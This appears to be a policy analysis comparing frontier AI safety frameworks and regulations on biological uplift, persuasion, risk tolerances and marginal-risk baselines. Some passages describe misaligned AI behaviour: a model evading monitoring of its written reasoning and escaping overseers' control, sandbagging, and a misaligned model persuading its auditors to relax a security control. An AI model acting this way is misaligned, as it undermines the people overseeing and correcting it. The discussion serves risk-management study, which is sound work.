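A developer could protect its model weights using one of ISO's separate information security standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001, so the gap on weights in the ISO column matters less than it appears to.

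### A model that helps novices make a pathogen

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in three weeks. It trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations, has $2 billion in annual revenue and has signed the EU Code. It then receives the results of an uplift study, in which novices who used the model completed 12 of the 20 steps needed to grow a harmless virus, while those with only a search engine completed seven. The results suggest that the model could help a novice make a pathogen, but they don't prove it because the virus was harmless.

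Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon.

#### Company policy

The next step depends on the company's policy. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would have to decide whether five extra steps count as "meaningful" help. If they do, the model has High capability and needs the matching safeguards before release.

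The other policies that METR compared would lead to different results:

- *Amazon* set its threshold at help that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. Completing 12 of 20 steps probably isn't enough, so the model might not cross it.
- *Microsoft* would rate the model High if it meaningfully helped someone with, say, a science degree to make a known weapon, and Critical if it significantly lowered the barriers for someone with little skill. In either case, the company would have to bring the risk down to medium.
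- *Meta* wouldn't release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate.
- *xAI* used a test of refusals. It would deploy a model that answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

A model that can teach virology very well could still pass xAI's test if it refused 96 out of 100 virology questions. Measuring refusals is reasonable, since a user can't benefit from an answer the model won't give. But the result depends on which questions the test includes, and a patient attacker might find other ways of asking.

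#### ISO standard

A developer that followed ISO 31000 would regard the study as new information about a risk, and would analyze, evaluate and treat that risk again.

The standard does not require the developer to delay the release. If its criteria allow the remaining risk, the developer can release the model on schedule and need not tell anyone outside the company about the study.

#### NIST guidance

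Under NIST's draft, the developer's team would also check which attackers in its threat profiles resemble the novices in the study. It would then estimate the marginal risk, which could be small if a rival's model already gives novices the same help.

If the risk was substantial, the developer could restrict who gets help with laboratory work or delay the release, but the guidance is voluntary and doesn't require either.

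#### EU Code

Under the Code, a developer that judges the risk unacceptable can't continue to develop, sell or use the model until it has taken measures to make the risk acceptable. The same applies if the developer can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, so a bad result halfway through training could require action.

Unless an exception applies, the developer also needs outside evaluators. Three weeks is very little time to find them, give them access and respond to their findings, so the developer would probably have to delay the release.

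#### SB 53

In California, releasing the model would break the law if the developer had promised in its published framework to hold back any model with these abilities. It would not break the law if the developer had promised only a review by senior staff and had carried one out.

A worrying test result isn't a critical safety incident, so the developer doesn't have to alert the state straight away. The developer can instead report the result in the risk summary that it publishes with the model or, if employees are already using the model, in its next confidential summary to the state.

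If the developer had also signed the White House Accord, its internal team would have to make sure someone dealt with the problem, and its board committee would receive a report. The Accord wouldn't require the developer to delay the release.

#### Where the duties stop matching

A developer could use one good uplift study, one analysis of how an attack might happen and one set of safeguard tests as most of the evidence for all five instruments. The duties differ in how the safeguards are judged. The developer decides everywhere whether they are good enough, but only in Europe can a regulator reject its reasoning about the risk and order it to withdraw the model.

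The duties diverge further if something goes wrong. Suppose the developer releases the model with strong safeguards, and an intruder copies the weights a month later.

The developer would have five days after learning of the theft to tell the European Commission, but California's rule on stolen weights wouldn't apply until someone was hurt. NIST would recommend reporting the incident, while ISO 31000 gives no specific instruction on this. The developer's own policy might not mention outside reporting at all. California's emergency services office could therefore learn of the theft later than the Commission, even if the developer and the stolen model were both in San Francisco.

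## Disagreement over which harms to cover

Frameworks for dual-use AI nearly all cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. They disagree about harms such as political manipulation, discrimination and loss of privacy.

Most company frameworks follow the narrow view that a developer should choose a few catastrophic risks and examine each in depth. The broad view is that a developer should manage any serious harm its models could do to people, their rights or society. The EU's Code of Practice is closer to this view, since it covers harmful manipulation and tells developers to look for other risks too. NIST's Generative AI Profile is broader still, listing 12 risks that include bias, invented facts and environmental damage.

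One argument for the narrow view is that societies neglect disasters that haven't happened yet, whereas everyday harms have victims who can complain, sue and vote. Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* gives the example of pandemics. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for $1 to $2 per person per year. Governments didn't spend the money, and even after COVID they funded only a fraction of what was needed. Normal Tech still treats AI as an amplifier of dangers that society already faces, objects to recasting them as "AI safety" problems, and doesn't conclude that AI developers should take the lead.

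Supporters of the broad view worry that hypothetical disasters distract from present harms. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made this complaint in the Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). Her example was military AI, which armed forces already use to kill people.

### How OpenAI and Meta choose risks

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

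- *plausible*: someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm;
- *measurable*: tests can track the capability closely enough to indicate the danger;
- *severe*: the harm would reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars;
- *net new*: people couldn't have caused the same harm as cheaply or on the same scale with the tools of 2021; and
- *instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could reverse it.

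Meta chose the risks in its 2025 framework by similar rules.

An engineered epidemic meets all five criteria, while a biased hiring tool meets only some of them. Researchers can measure the bias, but the tool wouldn't kill thousands of people, employers discriminated long before AI, and a court can order an employer to stop.

The severity criterion also excludes many harms that are small for each victim. If criminals used a model to cheat ten million people out of $500 each, the total loss would be $5 billion, far below OpenAI's threshold. That exceeds the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, but the law counts only damage from a single incident, so it probably would not cover the fraud either.

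The best argument for these rules is that a developer has to prepare for some harms before release. It is too late to add a safeguard once an epidemic has started, whereas a developer can notice a harm that builds up slowly and change the model. The weakness of this argument is that people may not notice a slow harm until they depend on whatever is causing it.

The measurability criterion is harder to defend, because a danger can be just as serious when nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI's Research Categories, which include sandbagging, partly address this problem.

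### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework and came back in another

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion among its four tracked categories. OpenAI graded it from low to critical, as it did cybersecurity, but removed the category in April 2025.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

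OpenAI could have kept persuasion in the framework without setting a threshold by making it a Research Category. Nuclear and radiological capabilities are Research Categories even though they are hard to study. Leaving persuasion out entirely suggests that the difficulty of measuring it wasn't the only reason, and that OpenAI doubted persuasion could cause harm on the scale the framework was meant to address.

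OpenAI returned to the subject of manipulation in May 2026 in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference.

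OpenAI covers manipulation in less detail than the other risks and calls its approach "exploratory". For each of the other risks, it describes three tiers of capability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, but it does neither for manipulation.

OpenAI prefers to monitor manipulation after release instead of testing for it beforehand, arguing that a test of the model would miss the coordination that makes an influence operation deceptive. An operation might consist of a thousand fake accounts posting ordinary political opinions, and each message could be harmless by itself. But a test could still indicate how persuasive the messages would be, and therefore how much monitoring the company needs.

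### Orphan risks

Andrew Maynard, who studies the risks of new technologies, calls risks that lose their place in this way "orphan risks". In Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (July 2026), he compares voluntary safety frameworks and regulatory compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. The companies date and archive these documents, so readers can see when each risk appeared or disappeared.

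Maynard found that sudden, quantifiable dangers appear both in the documents companies write because the law requires them and in the frameworks they adopt voluntarily. He calls the gap between the risks covered in each the "safety differential". The main example is harmful manipulation, which companies describe readily in the legally required documents but mostly leave out of their voluntary frameworks. One exception is Google DeepMind, which added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, showing that a company can set thresholds for this risk.

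He identifies four filters that determine which risks stay in a company's own framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. The first two match criteria that OpenAI has published. The other two don't appear among those criteria and are harder to establish from documents. A framework can show that a company left a risk out, but only internal records or interviews could show that it did so because of what its competitors were doing.

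Maynard proposes defining risk as a threat to something people value, such as trust or autonomy, so that a harm doesn't have to cause deaths or financial losses before anyone manages it. This would bring manipulation back into scope, along with many other harms, and a company would still need a way to choose among them.

Anthropic's AI model Fable 5 drafted the original version of the paper under Maynard's direction on 2 and 3 July, according to Future of Being Human's *Just how good is Anthropic's Fable at researching and writing*. The model read the companies' frameworks and their revision histories, proposed four possible papers, and had three simulated referees score them. Maynard edited successive drafts and checked claims and citations, then spent three more days rewriting the text himself. He writes in Future of Being Human's *Publish or Perish* that he changed relatively little of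 the substance and that the model's ideas and analysis remain intact.

Anthropic is one of the four companies the paper compares, so an Anthropic product was used to help judge the company against its rivals. The paper is also a preprint, and simulated referees are no substitute for peer review. These are good reasons to be careful with the four filters, which rest on interpretation. These concerns matter less for the history of persuasion at OpenAI, which the company's own documents confirm.

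### Can AI persuade people better than experts can?

The dispute matters mainly if AI is more persuasive than a leaflet. The best evidence on this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and others. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

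In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a human or an AI model, without telling them which. The persuader tried to convince them of the position, and they then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. The figures below are average shifts in agreement compared with that group.

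| Persuader | Background | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions | 8.3 |
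| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | Six models from four companies | about 13 |

Although the human debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000, the highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans.

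AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were wrong.

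The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

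### From persuasion to severe harm

These experiments weaken the argument that persuasion is too hard to measure. Researchers can compare a model with control groups and skilled humans, which is more than they can safely do for many biological risks. There is also a good case that AI persuasion is a net new risk. The canvassers cost £140 an hour and could hold one conversation at a time, whereas a campaign using AI could hold thousands at once with enough computing power.

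The persuasion results don't establish that the harm would be severe. Hackenburg and colleagues measured ordinary persuasion on ordinary subjects, and persuading someone to support a policy or help a charity isn't harmful. Participants were paid to take part, and the political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few voters would talk to a stranger's chatbot for that long. In a real election, opposing campaigns could also use AI.

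The follow-up supports OpenAI's position on the last criterion, since an effect that mostly disappears isn't irremediable. But a campaign that persuaded people in the week before an election could change how they voted, even if the effect had mostly faded eight months later. The follow-up doesn't show how much of the effect remained after a week. The experiments also didn't test repeated conversations, which might sustain the effect.

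AI could cause severe harm more directly by persuading only a few people. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned model could influence the staff who audit it. Persuading three engineers to relax a security control for an afternoon could be enough, even if they changed their minds months later. The experiments don't test this, and such staff would presumably know that they were talking to an AI. They would also know the subject well, which helps a little. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

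On this evidence, OpenAI had reasonable grounds not to give persuasion the same status as biological weapons, but weak grounds for dropping it from the framework.

### Harm that no user asked for

NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-1, covers only deliberate misuse. CDT accepted this limit, since one document can't deal with everything, but pointed out that the draft doesn't explain how to prevent bias or accidental harm. It argued that much of the advice would still help with these problems, because a developer that forecasts a model's effects, tests it thoroughly and monitors it after release will catch some accidental harm as well as some misuse.

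That is true of the general steps but less so of the details. NIST's threat profiles, cybercrime calculations and identity checks are designed for human attackers. None of them fits a case like the Hugging Face breach, in which no malicious user asked OpenAI's models to attack the company.

Testing for misuse can increase the risk of an accident. Business Standard's *AGI safety paradox* reports that OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals of cyber requests for an internal evaluation. This is a sound way to measure what a criminal could get out of a model, but it also means the developer is running a model that is capable of hacking and has fewer restraints. The test environment therefore has to contain the model as well as keep intruders out.

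A developer could extend NIST's existing advice on precautions against insiders to the model itself, treating it as an untrustworthy employee. But the developer would have to find out whether the model can deceive its overseers or recognise a test, whereas an employee's abilities are fairly well known.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework divides loss of control into three tiers. At the lowest, a model behaves deceptively only in narrow situations where testers strongly prompt it to. At the second, it can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At the third, it can work alone for long periods, and its overseers can't reliably detect or rule out that it is escaping their control. OpenAI says these tiers are mostly exploratory, but testers can use them to look for behavior that a profile of a human attacker would not describe.

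### Would a longer list dilute the effort?

Defenders of the narrow view reply that a company with 30 priorities can't give any of them enough attention. They argue that few specialists can test for biological misuse, and that executives can read only so many reports before a launch. By this argument, OpenAI's entry on manipulation is short because regulators added a subject that the company doesn't know how to manage.

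Nobody seems to have measured how many more resources a longer list of harms would require. The people who test a model's knowledge of virology aren't the ones who would test its effect on voters, so the two kinds of testing compete mainly for money, computing time and managers' attention. A large developer can probably do both, but a small one might have to choose between them.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, suggests how long a list of harms could get. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 categories of risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over five years. The survey defined a catastrophe as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society. Under a scenario with better safeguards, five categories stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities,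 weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

These are rather alarming judgements. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance for each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. The risks surely overlap, which would lower the figure. The financial threshold is also low for a worldwide harm, at roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output, so a harm such as unemployment could reach it without anything like an epidemic.

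Still, the survey makes it difficult to argue that only weapons, hacking and runaway AI could be catastrophic. Whether AI developers should manage the other harms is a separate question. A company can test whether its model helps people make a virus, but it can't determine by testing before release how the model will affect inequality. Governments also have better tools for dealing with inequality, such as taxes and competition law.

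The other common reply is that a harm can fall outside a safety framework and still be covered by another policy. OpenAI restricts political campaigning and investigates influence operations, and discrimination and fraud are already illegal in many places. Maynard objects that when persuasion moved to OpenAI's other policies, it lost its published thresholds, the responses OpenAI had committed to in advance, and a public record of how the company's thinking changed. The reply would be stronger if OpenAI named the policy that covers each excluded harm and the person responsible for it, and reported the results.

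### Evidence that could change minds

Supporters of the narrow view could change their minds if a field experiment during a real election showed that repeated conversations with AI affected how people voted and that the effect lasted until polling day. They could also do so if a model in a controlled test persuaded trained staff to weaken a safeguard. The controlled test would probably influence OpenAI more, because it would connect persuasion to dangers the company already tracks.

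Supporters of a broad list of harms might accept a shorter one if follow-up studies found that the effects of even repeated AI persuasion fade within days, or if companies published figures showing that their other policies catch most influence operations. Evidence that adding new categories had delayed biological or cyber testing would also strengthen the case for a shorter list.

Better evidence would not resolve all of the disagreement. OpenAI measures severity by deaths, injuries and economic damage. A foreign government that used deception to swing an election might cause none of these, and experiments cannot determine whether that harm should count as severe.

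## Disagreement over how much risk is acceptable

Two developers can agree that a model mustn't help anyone start an epidemic and still disagree about whether to release it. No safeguard works every time, so a developer that releases a capable model accepts some risk. It can decide how much in three ways:

- *A capability threshold*: the model needs stronger safeguards once it can give a novice meaningful help with a pathogen.
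- *A stated risk tolerance*: the yearly chance that the model contributes to an epidemic must stay below a figure that the developer set in advance.
- *A limit on marginal risk*: the model may add only a little to the danger that already exists without it.

Thresholds and baselines can overlap. OpenAI's biological threshold, for example, is met only if a model provides more help than the baseline of tools available in 2021.

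### Capability thresholds

A developer can test whether a model gives good advice on growing viruses, but not how many people want to grow one as a weapon. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. Schuett and others at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) took the same position in their comments on NIST's first draft.

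A company would still first decide how much risk is acceptable, then set its capability thresholds at the point where a model would exceed that limit. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to determine which safety measures are adequate.

Most AI companies have skipped that first step. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes frameworks with clear thresholds at which a developer may pause until it has "sufficient mitigations". Like OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", that phrase doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

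*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that capability thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible and often leave out conditions outside the model. If a well-funded terrorist group started recruiting biologists, the risk from existing models would rise, but their test scores would stay the same.

### Stated risk tolerances

Under a published limit set by the US Federal Aviation Administration, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely may happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, calculate that this is one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane. Because the regulator sets the limit, a manufacturer can't loosen it when a new plane is behind schedule.

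The UK nuclear industry uses two limits. A risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Operators generally have to reduce risks between the two limits as far as is reasonably practicable.

A number like this makes it harder for a company to look at its test results and then declare whatever risk they show acceptable. Koessler and colleagues also argue that risk limits help a company spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers. And a company that commits to a level of risk, rather than to a particular safeguard, can more easily replace a safeguard when it finds a better one.

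The aviation figure wouldn't transfer easily to AI. If people had a billion conversations a day with a model, one catastrophe per billion conversations would mean one every day. The aviation limit also covers aircraft failures, not hijackings. Engineers can test a part until it breaks, but someone trying to misuse a model will look for whatever the testers missed.

#### Paired indicators

Campos and colleagues propose a way to turn a tolerance into something a developer can measure:

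1. The developer sets a tolerance. One illustration is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Ideally the tolerance would also put a number on the severity, such as the amount of economic damage.
2. It builds a *risk model*, a step-by-step account of how the model's abilities could lead to that harm, with an estimate for each step.
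3. It chooses a *key risk indicator*, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and sets a limit for it.
4. It pairs this with a *key control indicator*, which measures how well the safeguards work, and sets a minimum for that too.

If the risk indicator crosses its limit, the control indicator must meet its minimum. If the developer can't achieve this, it pauses development.

The tolerance and the two indicators depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. For a fixed tolerance, a model that completes 40% of the hacking tasks might need safeguards that stop 90% of attempts at misuse, while one that completes 70% might need safeguards that stop 99%. Under an ordinary capability threshold, the more capable model would also need stronger safeguards, but the developer would have no way to explain why 99% is the right figure.

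The developer still has to connect a test score to a real attack. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large US company by ten percentage points. If the experts are wrong, both indicators will be wrong, and the developer could meet them while exceeding its risk tolerance.

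Other proposals take a similar approach. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting AI systems by expected harm and fixing the response to each tier in advance. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that nuclear engineers use to trace possible paths to an accident.

#### Who would choose the number?

Campos and colleagues knew of no AI developer that had explicitly set a tolerance of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework no credit on this point because it specified only "severe harm". California's SB 53 puts numbers on severity but doesn't set an acceptable probability.

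Koessler et al. and Campos et al. both think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears it. A model that helps with pathogens may also speed up vaccine research, so someone has to decide how many expected deaths the expected cures would justify. Developers' greater knowledge of the technology doesn't give them special authority on this question.

A regulator would also have to decide whether to limit each danger separately or all of them together. A model could stay just within its limits for biology, hacking and loss of control and still pose more total risk than anyone intended to allow. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often include nothing on how to add risks up.

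### Limits on marginal risk

A developer can only affect marginal risk, the part of a risk that depends on its own decision. If a textbook in every university library explains a procedure, a model that refuses to explain it protects almost nobody and hinders students. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls focusing on marginal risk generally sensible and says that marginal risk is easier to measure than total risk.

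European transport regulators use a related principle, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) favours judging models with published weights by marginal risk, but acknowledges that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

Marginal risk measures how much risk a model adds compared with a baseline. The developer still has to choose that baseline and decide how much added risk is too much.

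### An invented calculation

The figures below are invented to show how the three approaches work for a model that could help people make a dangerous pathogen.

| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| People who try to make the pathogen each year | 100 |
| Each person's chance of success without AI | 1 in 10,000 |
| Added chance with the model's full help | 4 in 10,000 |
| Share of these people whom safeguards stop from getting help | 90% |
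| Deaths from each successful attack | 10,000 |

Without AI, the expected harm is 100 × 1/10,000 × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year.

If the developer releases the model, ten people get past the safeguards, and the model adds an average of 10 × 4/10,000 × 10,000 = 40 deaths a year. There would be one extra attack about every 250 years, so in most years the model would cause no additional deaths.

Suppose the developer has set a limit of 50 expected deaths a year. The next table changes one thing at a time.

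| What changes | Expected deaths a year | Within the limit of 50? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | Yes |
| 1,000 people try, not 100 | 400 | No |
| The model adds 0.4 in 10,000, not 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Safeguards stop 99%, not 90% | 4 | Yes |
| There are no safeguards | 400 | No |
| The baseline includes a rival's unrestricted model, which already adds 3 in 10,000 | 10 | Yes |
| The limit covers total risk, with no baseline subtracted | 140 | No |

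A developer would struggle to tell whether there are 100 would-be attackers or 1,000, and an error of that size reverses the decision. The decision is just as sensitive to the share of attackers that safeguards stop. With 100 attackers, raising that share from 90% to 99% cuts the number who get through from ten to one, even though the improvement looks small.

Under a capability threshold, the developer wouldn't need to know how many attackers there are. If a model made a person five times as likely to succeed, that would probably count as meaningful help, so the model would need safeguards whether 100 people tried or 1,000. But the developer couldn't use the threshold to judge whether safeguards that stopped 90% of attackers were enough.

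The result also depends on circumstances outside the model, as *CENTRY* (2026) points out. The paper defines AI risk as expected harm over a set period and proposes a "risk budget" that limits how much each component of an AI system may contribute to that risk. A developer with such a budget would have to repeat the calculation whenever the system or its use changed.

### The dispute over baselines

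Adding the rival's model to the baseline cut the marginal risk in the table from 40 deaths to 10, but it made nobody safer. With the rival's model available, the expected toll is already 400 deaths a year, and the new model raises it to 410. The developer could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only half of the attackers and still stay within its limit of 50 additional deaths.

GovAI lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's previous model. Competitors' models also become a baseline under clauses like OpenAI's, which take into account rivals with weaker safeguards. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently specify whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

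If the baseline for judging a new model's risk includes other AI models, each release raises that baseline. Total risk can then grow unnoticed, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that this growth could be exponential, although it accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful. A blunter post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, calls marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It gives the example of a biology laboratory with a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, which few people would excuse on the grounds that others were just as careless.

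Measuring marginal risk can also leave a harm out of every company's risk assessment. Suppose two companies each offer an unrestricted model that adds 3 in 10,000 to an attacker's chance of success, and together the models cause 300 expected deaths a year. If either company withdrew its model, attackers would switch to the other, so each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero.

A baseline that includes other AI models is the right one for predicting what would happen if a single developer held back its model, but not for deciding how much risk the industry as a whole may create. A developer could report its model's risk relative to both that baseline and a world without AI, and a regulator that can restrict every model at once should give more weight to the latter.

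That comparison will get harder to make as AI spreads into search engines and laboratory software, and it doesn't work for every danger. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates risk without AI from historical rates and case studies, but notes that loss of control has no such baseline because that risk doesn't exist without AI.

### What researchers have been able to measure

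#### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct evidence on how much AI raises a novice's chances comes from the randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance in an equipped laboratory on tasks that modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but not AI tools, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off.

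The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). One of the available models was o3, which had done well against experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. A model that can answer an expert's questions evidently can't always guide a beginner. The models often supplied incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

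AI may still have helped people in the trial, because so few finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks, which included pipetting and measuring RNA. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes everything from a somewhat lower chance of success with AI to more than double the chance.

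The estimated ratio for the three core tasks together was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. In the invented calculation, without safeguards, a ratio of 1.32 would mean 32 extra deaths a year and 2.35 would mean 135. The limit of 50 falls between these figures, so even the largest trial of its kind couldn't settle that decision. Applying the ratio this way is also a guess, because the participants had a stocked laboratory and no reason to hide.

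Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Developers have since released stronger models, and people may get better at using them. The Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders with a representative on the trial's advisory board. The funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered the main outcome before participants began.

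#### Models of cyberattacks

Cybercrime should be easier to estimate because it happens all the time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack. The paper first estimates these factors without AI, then how they would change if an AI model could complete particular tasks on two hacking tests.

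Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts. The results suggested that the AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine.

To check the method, Murray and colleagues also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. These differences compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, so the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold.

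The data are also poor, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often hide successful attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Several of them also worked on the paired-indicator framework, so this warning comes from people who want quantitative methods to succeed.

Expert judgement is a weak point in biology as well. Before Hong's trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it, and both figures were much too high. A risk model based on those forecasts would have included the assumption that AI more than doubled a novice's chances of completing the tasks.

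### Is a guessed number better than none?

Some critics want developers to publish numbers anyway. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five company frameworks dated from December 2023 to March 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, published the essay in a series whose authors speak only for themselves.

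Collman and colleagues object that the companies list the dangers they can foresee and then act as if all others were negligible. Anthropic, for instance, left persuasion out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the subject well enough. Collman and colleagues would accept the omission if Anthropic could support a claim that the chance of catastrophe from persuasion was below a stated figure.

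Testers may also fail to find a model's dangerous abilities, and none of the five frameworks adequately allowed for this. Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate how often testers miss such abilities, how well their safeguards work, and how much remaining risk they will accept. They argue that even a rough guess at the chance of disaster from unforeseen causes would help, because 20%, 2% and 0.2% have very different practical implications.

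They also think frontier research is very likely to cause extinction-level disasters, and they expect honest estimates to support stopping it. Their argument about numbers doesn't depend on that belief. Several of the frameworks they reviewed have since changed.

The usual reply is that false precision is worse than an honest judgement in words. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk scores can hide uncertainty and mislead people who use them to compare dangers or allocate resources. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. In the invented calculation, a developer could cut the estimate from 400 deaths to 40 by assuming 100 attackers instead of 1,000, and nobody could prove the assumption wrong.

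Numerical risk estimates rely on guesses, so a single number shouldn't decide a release. Developers should still disclose the number, because calling a risk "low" relies on the same guesses but hides them. Giving a range avoids most of the false precision. An estimate such as "between 4 and 400 deaths a year, mainly because we don't know how many people would try" makes the uncertainty clear and helps the developer see what to investigate next.

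A developer can also allow for the uncertainty with a safety margin, as the EU's Code of Practice requires. If its estimate of deaths could be ten times too low and its limit is 50, it would release the model only if the estimate was five or lower.

Developers have little basis for calculating the risk from dangers that nobody has thought of. If a developer published a figure of 5% for that risk, it would mostly show how worried the developer is. That would still be useful to a regulator, especially if the developer's other public statements expressed less concern.

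### Data that would settle it

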